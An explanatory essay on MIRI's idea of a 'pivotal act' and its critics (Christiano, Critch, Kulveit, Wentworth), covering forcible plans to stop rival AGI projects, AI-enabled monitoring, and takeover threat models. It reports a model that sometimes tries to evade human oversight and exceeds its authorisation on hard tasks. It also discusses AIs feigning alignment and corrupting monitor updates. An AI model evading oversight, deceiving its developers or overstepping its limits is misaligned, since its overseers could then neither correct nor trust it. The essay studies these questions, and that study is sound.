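# Pivotal acts: MIRI's case for one decisive AI action and the case against acting unilaterally

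## What a pivotal act is and how MIRI came to the idea

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action that ends the danger of someone building an AI that destroys the world, or at least makes a good outcome far more likely. People who use the term usually imagine a group carrying out the act with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work or more. Even if one group learns to build an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably does what its builders intend without catastrophic side effects, other companies and governments can still build AGIs that are not aligned. If the pessimists are right, one such failure is enough to kill everyone, so a safe system protects nobody unless someone also does something about the unsafe ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit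 he co-founded as the Singularity Institute, developed the idea over more than a decade, starting from a much more ambitious plan.

### The 2004 plan: an AI that acts for humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described what he then wanted a superintelligence to do. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same correction to everyone. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, had thought longer, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed in these ways together. It would then act only where the results agree.

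In Yudkowsky's sketch of CEV, parts of which he was already revising in the same document, agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. It should also take less agreement to rule something out than to push humanity toward a particular future. Where people's extrapolated wishes scatter too widely to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. CEV was only meant as a first step, since humanity's extrapolated wish might be to replace it with something else.

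An AI of this kind takes no orders. Yudkowsky thought the programmers, "ordinary shmucks" like anyone else, had no right to a larger vote than other people, so he forbade them to adjust a running CEV. They could refuse to launch it, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. After launch they would have no special role. Such a system was later called a Sovereign, meaning an AI that acts on its own judgement to shape the long-term future. The 2004 text doesn't use the word. Pablo's *Sovereign AI*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

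Yudkowsky never says how a CEV system would deal with rival AIs. He warns of a "plentiful supply of dabblers" whose task gets easier every year as computers improve, but he assumes that his own project will finish first. On where a CEV would get its power, he writes that a process of this sort "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". He also hopes it will give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The natural reading is that an AI this powerful, acting on a near-universal wish to stay alive, would stop later dabblers as a matter of course. But this is an inference, and if it is wrong, the plan includes no way to stop them.

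In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Bill Hibbard (2005) pointed out that the AI might find no coherent volition and decline to go further, and asked what would then prevent others from building superintelligence by other methods. Yudkowsky had written that stopping before the final launch would leave humanity "no worse off than before". That was true, but humanity would still face the same danger from the dabblers. Hibbard also doubted that a small institute would beat Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and expected the government to seize the project if it did. He cited the precedent of George Davida, a computer scientist whom the US government threatened with prison over his 1977 patent application for an encryption device.

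### From a Sovereign to a limited task

The principle behind CEV, that programmers must not load an AI with their own favourite values, was still central to Yudkowsky's thinking in 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he called it "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he said on the subject. By 2013 he was at least flexible about who would build the AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* he said the work need not happen at MIRI, so long as some project took the danger seriously from the ground up.

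The larger change, between about 2014 and 2017, was in what the first AI should be for. Much of this thinking appeared on Arbital, an online reference work where Yudkowsky wrote up his ideas on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts the Sovereign with a Task AGI, which carries out limited jobs that its operators choose. A Task AGI might be easier to make safe for several reasons. It can stop and ask its users what they meant. It needs only as much power as the job requires. A task has an end, after which the system has nothing left to maximise. And a description of one safe job, though hard to write, should be shorter than a description of everything that humans value. Even so, the entry suggests only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

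A drawback of a Task AGI is that its operators hold its power for as long as they use it, and could be tempted to turn it to their own ends. For this reason, Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* ranks fully autonomous AGI as the kind with the least moral hazard, though also the hardest to build.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had his own proposals for AI that defers to people, doubted in the comments that the trade was worth it. He argued that an AI that has to consult humans on every medium-term decision would soon become impractical, and that carrying out instructions sensibly already requires good predictions of what the user wants, so the AI might as well predict the instructions too. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI might make someone a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making and its long-run effects on society. He gave a probability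 of more than 50% that a Sovereign would be a lot harder to build. Neither changed the other's mind, and the case for the Task AGI still rests on an untested judgement about how hard each kind of AI would be to build.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* still treats CEV as a goal, but for a project's second AI, because CEV is open-ended, refers back to itself, and depends on value-laden terms. If AGI is twenty years away or less, the entry recommends a Task AGI that performs "some relatively simple pivotal act". People can then agree in advance to attempt CEV once the immediate danger is over. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good move for unenhanced humans at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

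### MIRI's eight steps

MIRI (2017) explained the strategic reasoning in a fundraising post that December. It started from a good outcome, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could work on now.

1. *Good long-run outcomes.* Humanity works out what future it wants and brings it about. Very little is known yet about what that future should be, and anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
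2. *A stable period.* To avoid that haste, people need time to improve their judgement and to solve alignment fully, including for autonomous AGI.
3. *An end to the acute risk period.* This is MIRI's name for the time during which some group could destroy the world by building AGI. It has to end before the stable period can begin.
4. *A risk-mitigating technology.* MIRI expected that ending the period would take some new technology, and thought several candidates plausible.
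5. *Task-directed AGI to develop it.* MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. If early systems were usable safely at all, they could automate the fairly small set of science and engineering tasks required.
6. *Minimal aligned AGI.* Developers should build a system with just enough capability for those tasks.
7. *An adequate project with real understanding.* The builders need a technical lead long enough to spend on safety, along with good security and leaders who will not object if the technical staff have to delete the code. They also need to know which part of their system is solving which problem.
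8. *Early steering toward alignable designs.* MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

The pivotal act is the action that accomplishes step 3, and steps 4 to 8 describe what MIRI thought it would take. In the first three steps, MIRI argues for taking more time to settle the future and removing whatever is causing the hurry. It doesn't argue until step 4 that this time must come from a new technology, and from AGI in particular. Someone could accept the first three steps and try to gain the time another way, such as through a treaty.

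*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects two misreadings of the chain. The eight steps were MIRI's best guess at how things would have gone if they went well, not MIRI's own plan of action, as some readers had thought. MIRI could make that guess and still think that things probably wouldn't go well. It placed its own research at step 8, and believed that no existing project met all the conditions in step 7.

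A "minimal aligned AGI" is an aligned AGI with the least *capability* that will do the job. Some readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as though developers should do the least safety work they could get away with. Each added capability is another thing to align and another possible source of error, so the developer should make the system as safe as possible and also require as little of it as possible. Limiting capability is no substitute for safety, and a good plan should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. When one reader asked about running a system with a known flaw at a scale too small for the flaw to matter, the reply was that a project that has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state.

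A commenter in the same discussion complained that MIRI had never explained why it changed its mind about the Sovereign. The Arbital entries contain an argument for the change, but they don't explain when or why the people involved were convinced by it.

### The definition and its guard

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". A second definition, closer to how researchers talk, is events that "upset the current gameboard" by ensuring a win or drastically raising its probability. Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. That made it awkward to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since wrecking the world is presumably much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to split the entry. Good events kept the name "pivotal",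 bad ones became "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" now covers both.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. The concern is that stretching it would distort research priorities. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might prefer to study unemployed truck drivers because that project is sure to yield a paper. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but trucking jobs are only one small influence among thousands on relations between states. By this standard, almost anything would count as work on saving the world.

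Arbital illustrates the point with a deck of cards that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. Somebody deals until a black ace (disaster) or a red ace (success) turns up, or some other card stops the game. A card that makes the dealing 1% slower changes nothing important. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

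That last verdict rests on the second formula, which requires the act to change the nature of the game. The first formula, taken literally, would count the act as pivotal, because improving the odds of a good future by one percentage point makes an enormous difference, in expectation, a billion years from now. Arbital gives no threshold between one point and eighty, and concedes that nobody would need such qualitative sorting if they could put solid numbers on each intervention. The restriction on the term is best understood as a rule of thumb for people who can't calculate those numbers. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post defending the strict usage, objected that the term puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions.

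The examples are easier to use than the formulas.

| Class | Examples from Arbital |
|---|---|
| Pivotal | Uploading human researchers and running them at very high speed; enhancing human intelligence well beyond the smartest people alive; preventing all hostile superintelligences, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage |
| Borderline | A world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies; widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
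| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; making a billion dollars on the stock market; a costly and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points |
| Existential catastrophe | An unaligned AI takes over the universe |

Uploading means scanning a brain and running it as software. In Arbital's example, fifty uploaded researchers run 10,000 times faster than normal, so each gets about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload does not save the world by itself. It qualifies as pivotal because it lets them work much faster than everyone they are racing. A cancer cure would do great good but would not change that race. Arbital does not explain why the monitoring government is only borderline. Presumably it would hold off the danger only while it lasted and kept catching violators, and it would not directly bring anyone closer to an aligned AI.

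A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, also isn't a pivotal act. It would leave alignment unsolved and wouldn't stop any group from building AGI. An AI that could find such a proof would still matter a great deal, because it would be a sign of how close dangerous AGI may be.

It is harder to say whether delaying AGI counts as a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes applying the term to anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. According to a reply beneath the post, a delay can qualify if there is a plan for using the time. Six years would be enough, for example, for someone with a second plan that needs six years. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the work takes.

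### The broad sense and the narrow one

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force, secrecy or a group acting alone. A public programme of intelligence enhancement, run by many governments with everyone's consent, would qualify if it worked. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term more narrowly when he argues against pivotal acts. He means one group forcibly stopping all other AGI projects, as in Yudkowsky's stock example of burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. This sense excludes the enhancement programme, which uses no force. A raid that shut every laboratory for eighteen months, with no plan for what came next, would be forcible but would not meet Arbital's definition. Showing that the narrow kind of act is reckless would therefore not rule out many of the acts on Arbital's list. Nor would anyone be justified in attacking a data centre just because humanity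 needs some pivotal act.

However, defenders of the idea can't rely entirely on the broad sense. The acute risk period ends only when no other group is going to build an AI that kills everyone. Uploaded researchers or enhanced humans would still have to stop other groups from building one, whether through persuasion, a treaty, force, or a safe design that those groups preferred to their own.

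## The argument that a single decisive act is necessary

In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued that holding back would not stop other groups from building a lethal AI, and that someone would have to use a powerful AGI to stop them. He made this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The argument has five steps, and its core is in items 4 to 7.

1. *The ability to destroy the world spreads.* GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading group could destroy the world with an AGI, five more groups could. After that, weaker and weaker groups could do it with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power.
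2. *Restraint by the leaders only delays this.* If every powerful group held back, a weaker one would get there later. The time limit disappears only if progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
3. *A weak, safe system doesn't stop anyone else.* A sponge is very safe, Yudkowsky writes, but building one doesn't keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
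4. *So someone must use a powerful AGI for one very large task.* While only one or a few groups have AGI, they have to carry out an act that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one.
5. *No weak pivotal act exists.* An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other AGI project.

Items 9 and 11 explain why this is such bad news. The builders would be running a system that could kill everyone, and would rely on its design to prevent that, much as reactor operators rely on a nuclear core's design to prevent a meltdown. They also couldn't train the AI through a thousand failed attempts at a pivotal act, so it would have to learn in safe, easily repeated conditions and then perform in dangerous and unfamiliar ones.

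If steps 1 to 3 are true, the other groups have to be stopped somehow, but it doesn't follow that a single act has to stop them or that an AI has to perform it. Most of the criticism concerns the move from the first claim to the other two.

Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so the objection that MIRI demands a proof of perfect safety does not answer his argument. He thinks the hard part is building an AGI that isn't nearly certain to kill everyone, and that a project that managed this could probably get the chance under 5% with slightly more effort. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, since people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

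### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AGI that builds nanomachines to find and destroy every GPU in the world. He says he doesn't advocate this. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and considers it a mild overestimate. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss seriously, so he chose one that he doesn't want anyone to perform. This lets him discuss the power required and still tell an outraged listener that he has no such plan.

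The plan would be bad even by Yudkowsky's own standards. The nanomachines would have to find chips in the open world, and the builders would have to align the AI's handling of every complication they met there. In a 2021 debate about alignment that MIRI published, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, that he had another act in mind, which he didn't name. He said it would be easier to align but just as far outside the Overton window.

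He also uses the gauge to test alignment proposals, asking whether they would work on an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many fail because the AI they describe either couldn't do anything so powerful or wouldn't be easy to align if it could. The test is fair only if the gauge is set at about the right level of power, which depends on the act he hasn't named. If the easiest pivotal act needs far less power than destroying every GPU, some of the proposals he rejects might be good enough.

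### How fast the danger spreads

Yudkowsky gives no calculation for his figure of five more groups within two years. In the conversation with Ngo, he gave a range, saying that at best there would be three months to two years when very few groups have AGI.

The leading companies are now less than two years apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it outperformed every rival, including Anthropic's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, a single release changed which company leads. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

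This supports the claim that abilities spread quickly, but only indirectly, since nobody has shown that any of these models could destroy the world. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so public rankings may understate their lead. A company whose AI does much of its research might pull further ahead. If the gap does stay at a few months, step 4 becomes both more urgent and harder, because the leader would have only those few months to align a very powerful AGI, check it and use it.

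Yudkowsky allows that a complete worldwide halt would lift the time limit, so the claim that restraint only delays the danger depends on his prediction that no such halt will happen. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a direct response to the list, Paul Christiano disputed his confidence in that prediction. Christiano thought that winning limits on powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival. He also wrote that keeping everyone from building powerful AI takes a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the pressure to defect was much smaller.

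### Whether a weak pivotal act could exist

Yudkowsky argues against weak pivotal acts, saying that people have looked for one without success. If the task needed only human ability, people could do it now without AI. They can't, because the groups they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The task therefore needs an AI that can do things people couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI wouldn't be weak enough to be safe. He writes that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue for good science might be "cool", but it wouldn't stop any of these groups.

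The AI must exceed human ability in some way, but that doesn't make it able to kill everyone. It might just be fast, cheap and available in thousands of copies. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general version of this point in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). In his view, much of Yudkowsky's list depends on sorting AIs into weak ones, which are safe but can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. If abilities grow continuously, even steeply, there will be systems in between. One might be slightly superhuman in some field and still bad at planning to kill everyone. Another might try to deceive its developers but do it badly enough for them to notice, learn from it and slow down. Kulveit adds that continuity doesn't guarantee safety, because people could align individual systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless.

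A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. As AI improves, it crosses one threshold where it could kill everyone and another where it could help people perform a pivotal act, and the argument requires only that the lethal threshold come first. This seems to me the clearest statement of the disagreement, and either threshold could come first even if progress is smooth. Yudkowsky expects the lethal one to come first because he thinks stopping every other AI project would take something like nanotechnology, and an AI that can build nanotechnology can also kill everyone. That reasoning fails if something milder would be enough to stop the other projects.

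Ngo had suggested a middle case, an AI far better than people at mathematics but with no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky answered that if proving theorems could save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He thought a shallow system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, but he expected deeper mathematical ability to come with other abilities. Even if Ngo is right that such an AI would be safe, nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop a rival AGI project.

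Christiano also rejects the claim that an AI would have to go straight from safe practice to a huge, unfamiliar task. He expects developers to train early systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that involve many people at first and fewer as automation advances. Even a project as large as developing nanotechnology would then consist mostly of steps the AIs had practised.

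### Christiano's step-by-step alternative

Christiano thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided. In his view, aligned AIs can gradually lower the risk from unaligned ones, so no particular act has to be decisive.

They can do this partly by advancing alignment research. Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. People would still have to judge the results, but he points out that in almost every field checking work is much easier than producing it.

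Aligned AIs can also demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, which might make companies and governments more willing to hold back. And they can use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed the weaknesses in the world's computers, an unaligned AI built later will find it harder to take over those computers.

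In the exchange about the two thresholds, Kulveit suggested aiming for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone, as none can today. The commenter wanted that too, but doubted that defenders would manage it in time. They would need protection against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, tricks that start a nuclear war and much else, and some defences may be harder to build than the attacks. Laws and distrust would hold back the defenders but not a runaway AI. Securing nuclear weapons against hacking, for instance, might require giving an AI access to their control systems, which a military would probably refuse to do. The commenter conceded that people might survive one failed defence, except against nanomachines. Kulveit gave no plan for reaching his goal, and neither does Christiano, who says he states most of his disagreements without argument.

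Yudkowsky had a different objection when Ngo proposed using AI to speed up alignment research. The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He thought that if people could align an AI well enough for that, they should carry out a less demanding pivotal act first.

Recent evidence gives Christiano some support on timing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, which seems to have begun in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. AIs have become much better at demanding intellectual work without any sign that they could already kill everyone. They are still far from the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, so his warning about AIs that solve alignment remains untested.

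However, the acceleration may not extend to alignment research. The measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Much of alignment research involves such tasks. If Epoch AI is right, AI may be helping people build more powerful AI faster than it helps them make AI safe.

Christiano's plan also needs AIs that researchers can trust with safety work, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also acknowledged in its launch material, as The Next Web reported, that Astra sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

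The finding doesn't show that Astra was trying to block progress on alignment. The drop accompanied ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Still, the result is awkward for Christiano. Because developers reward impressive work, he expected training to weed out AIs that hold back, yet Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards results. But OpenAI found the problem by experimenting on a model that hadn't killed anyone, which is how Christiano expects researchers to learn about alignment.

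Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only once AIs are dangerously capable, such as an AI changing its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems.

### One sharp turn or many small shifts

Kulveit went further in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, suggesting that people stop using the term. He called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. He argued that reducing the risk from AI is messy and ambiguous, and that inventing a story about nanomachines that destroy GPUs is much crisper, but carrying it out may be harder than solving the original problem. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

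Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so we can learn little from the lack of precedents. He thought AGI would destroy the world by default and saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. He argued that people who rely on a general rule against heroic solutions can't tell from the rule when a situation is the exception, and that they die when it is. In response to the objection that the tidy problem is harder, Bensinger said he thought concrete plans only make the existing difficulty easier to see. People who stay vague can feel optimistic because they never have to face the trade-offs.

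Kulveit answered that Bensinger had conflated two claims. He found it very implausible that no smooth path to safety exists. He found it plausible that humanity won't follow such a path without deliberate effort, but he thought this effort needn't take the form of one big event. He compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep failures from spreading. He also expected developers to find some alignment work profitable, because aligned systems may perform better, though he didn't think this would be enough by itself.

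Another participant pointed out a difficulty for Kulveit's side, which is that many plans sound helpful but even all of them together may not end the acute risk period. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance of never having one is about 81%, even though no single year's improvement is decisive. If the risk instead falls to 1% a year and stays there, the chance of getting through a century is only about 37%. So small shifts can be enough, but only if they keep driving the risk toward zero. Bensinger doubts that they will, and neither he nor Kulveit estimates how quickly the risk would fall.

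### Trouble inside the winning group

Even a successful pivotal act might not provide the long, calm period MIRI wanted from it. Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, imagines a limited AI that permanently removes the threat from all rival projects. The AI uploads a group of people with enhanced intelligence and gives them unlimited time to decide what kind of Sovereign to build. A majority of the group can vote to launch a Sovereign or to take away a member's right to vote.

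The group has been enhancing itself in stages, and its newest and most capable members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude them. This gives the newest members a reason to push for an immediate launch, using a popular design that nobody has analysed properly. They may well succeed, since they are probably the most persuasive in the group.

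Cederborg argues that such a design could hide a terrible flaw, citing a version of CEV in which a simulated parliament settles disagreements. This version turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed the flaw for years. He also argues that skill at building an AI that does what its designers intend may not help much in noticing that they intend the wrong thing.

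The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg acknowledges that each added detail makes it less likely. But he needs only one plausible case to refute the claim that people can safely leave all analysis of a Sovereign's goals until after a pivotal act. He also gives a simpler case, in which ordinary voters control the limited AI and launching a Sovereign requires a two-thirds majority. A majority that is large enough today but shrinking every year has a reason to launch now. The group in control therefore needs rules to keep its own factions from rushing. A treaty would need such rules too if it left anyone able to launch a Sovereign. This doesn't count against the claim that a pivotal act is necessary.

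## Critch's case against planning a pivotal act, and the replies

In a 2022 post, before Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, Andrew Critch argued that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever carries it out. He thinks the trouble would start as soon as a group adopted the plan, years earlier than in Cederborg's scenario, where it starts after the group has stopped its rivals.

Critch wrote about one AGI team forcibly shutting down all the others. He counted a method as forcible if it violated, or threatened to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. A team might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with AI-written campaigns against them, or demonstrate a powerful weapon and tell them to shut down "or else".

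### Harm before the act

Critch asks the reader to imagine hiring for a project that plans a pivotal act. It needs people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, so other institutions will distrust them and refuse to cooperate. As the team grows, its members will also distrust each other, because a new colleague with ordinary outside opinions might betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

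The plan also affects competitors, who will probably hear about it because staff change jobs and talk. They may fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They will also see that whoever finishes first gets to control the future and apply their own theory of alignment. Critch expects both pressures to make competitors more desperate and less careful, which would make an unaligned AGI more likely.

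One commenter doubted that this would speed up the race much, because companies already have many reasons to hurry. That is a fair point about commercial competition, but fear of attack is a different kind of reason, because a company can survive coming second in the market but not if the winner destroys its computers. It is hard to say how large the effect would be. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such acts, but he thought none of the leading AGI companies did, so he had no example of a company whose plan had frightened its rivals.

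### Who has to do the stopping

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

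Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second if "the group allows" is replaced with "the world allows". With that change the conclusion no longer follows, because the company with the AGI needn't be the one that stops the others. Before it reaches AGI, the company will probably have other surprising AI abilities that it can show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

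Critch separates two ideas that he thinks people confuse. Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He supports this and suggests non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because they would do less other damage than explosives. Idea B is that AGI companies should be the ones planning to build these weapons. He rejects it because of the harms above, and because an AGI directing an attack might be deceiving the people who ordered it.

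Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life". Critch half agreed, saying that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet. But he didn't think it was productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. His case therefore requires only that cooperation, even if unlikely to succeed, is a better thing to aim for than a unilateral attack.

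### From a pivotal act to a pivotal process

That June, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) wrote that he would aim instead for a pivotal outcome reached through a pivotal process. A pivotal outcome is a changed state of the world that puts humanity on a safe path, however it comes about. A pivotal process reaches such an outcome through many acts by many institutions.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would make the world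 safe, because he is interested in how people would bring it about.

Critch thinks the distributed route is safer because it can change the world piece by piece instead of all at once. Although coordinating many institutions is usually harder than acting alone, he thinks this route is also easier, because the institutions wouldn't keep alarming everyone else and nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people willing to break into other companies. He adds that the chief executive of such a laboratory would have to worry that one of those people might leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

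Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but concludes from this that no single actor should try to do the whole job.

### Wentworth: which route is more likely to work?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch lists the harms of planning a unilateral act but never compares its chances of success with those of the cooperative alternative. To prefer the cooperative route, someone has to believe either that it is about as likely to prevent extinction, or that a unilateral act would be so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher risk of extinction. Wentworth assumed that most critics believe the first, but thought Critch hadn't argued for it.

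Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the years of preparation it would require, and that nobody could build a team for an invasive act without frightening other laboratories. Wentworth replied that he had taken this into account and still thought aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude".

This is a very strong claim, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100. Even if the unilateral route were certain to succeed, the cooperative route would have at most a 1% chance. If the unilateral route had a 10% chance, the cooperative one would have at most 0.1%. Wentworth didn't show how he reached his estimate, and Critch never offered one of his own.

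Wentworth was pessimistic about governments because they had failed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, despite having plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He expected AI to be harder to ban because everyone understands the danger of a plague, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because AI makes far more money.

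Another commenter thought governments might respond differently to AI than to risky virus research, because the research threatens individual people more than states, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone else pointed out that Covid had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, so a worse disease could threaten states too.

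About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for the comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban. His example has also weakened. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, virologists kept the argument among themselves for years until Covid, after which President Trump prepared to crack down on their research. This shows that a government can turn against a field of research, but it was only one government, acting after a pandemic, and Yudkowsky expects the first comparable AI disaster to leave nobody alive to respond.

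### Yudkowsky: the immune system is vague

Yudkowsky replied to the second post that the immune system sounds mild only because Critch leaves out how anyone would enforce it. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill the political leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. He said he uses the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

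Other commenters under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* tried to fill in some of the missing detail. One, who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems, sketched a monitoring network that would be hard to hack. In this design, a cluster of computers inspects internet traffic. Each can send only fixed-format alerts to a supervisor machine that attackers can't reach directly. Each also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so the supervisor can detect a crash. A person reviews every alert before anything fires.

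But the engineer wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" was definite enough for a computer to detect. A detector that is too sensitive will destroy innocent people's equipment, perhaps in China or Russia, and one that isn't sensitive enough will miss the AI it is supposed to stop. Another commenter added that without updates the detector has to recognise new kinds of AI by old methods, but if the developers do update it, a rogue AI can attack them and corrupt the update.

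These problems support Yudkowsky's complaint, though a company that built the same system alone would face them too. His questions about force are hardest to answer for countries that refuse to join. Countries that join could secure their own networks and put emitters near their own data centres without a world dictatorship, but the danger would remain everywhere else. Yudkowsky is no more specific about the act he would prefer, so nobody can check whether it is less frightening than Critch's immune system.

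### Bensinger: don't make the subject shameful

Bensinger liked the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainy. He addressed his argument to people who doubt that a pivotal act will be necessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can't survive without one. Researchers who are too ashamed to discuss the subject will be unprepared if one is needed, or will rush into a bad plan at the last minute. He concluded that people who think a pivotal act is probably unnecessary should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma on pivotal acts.

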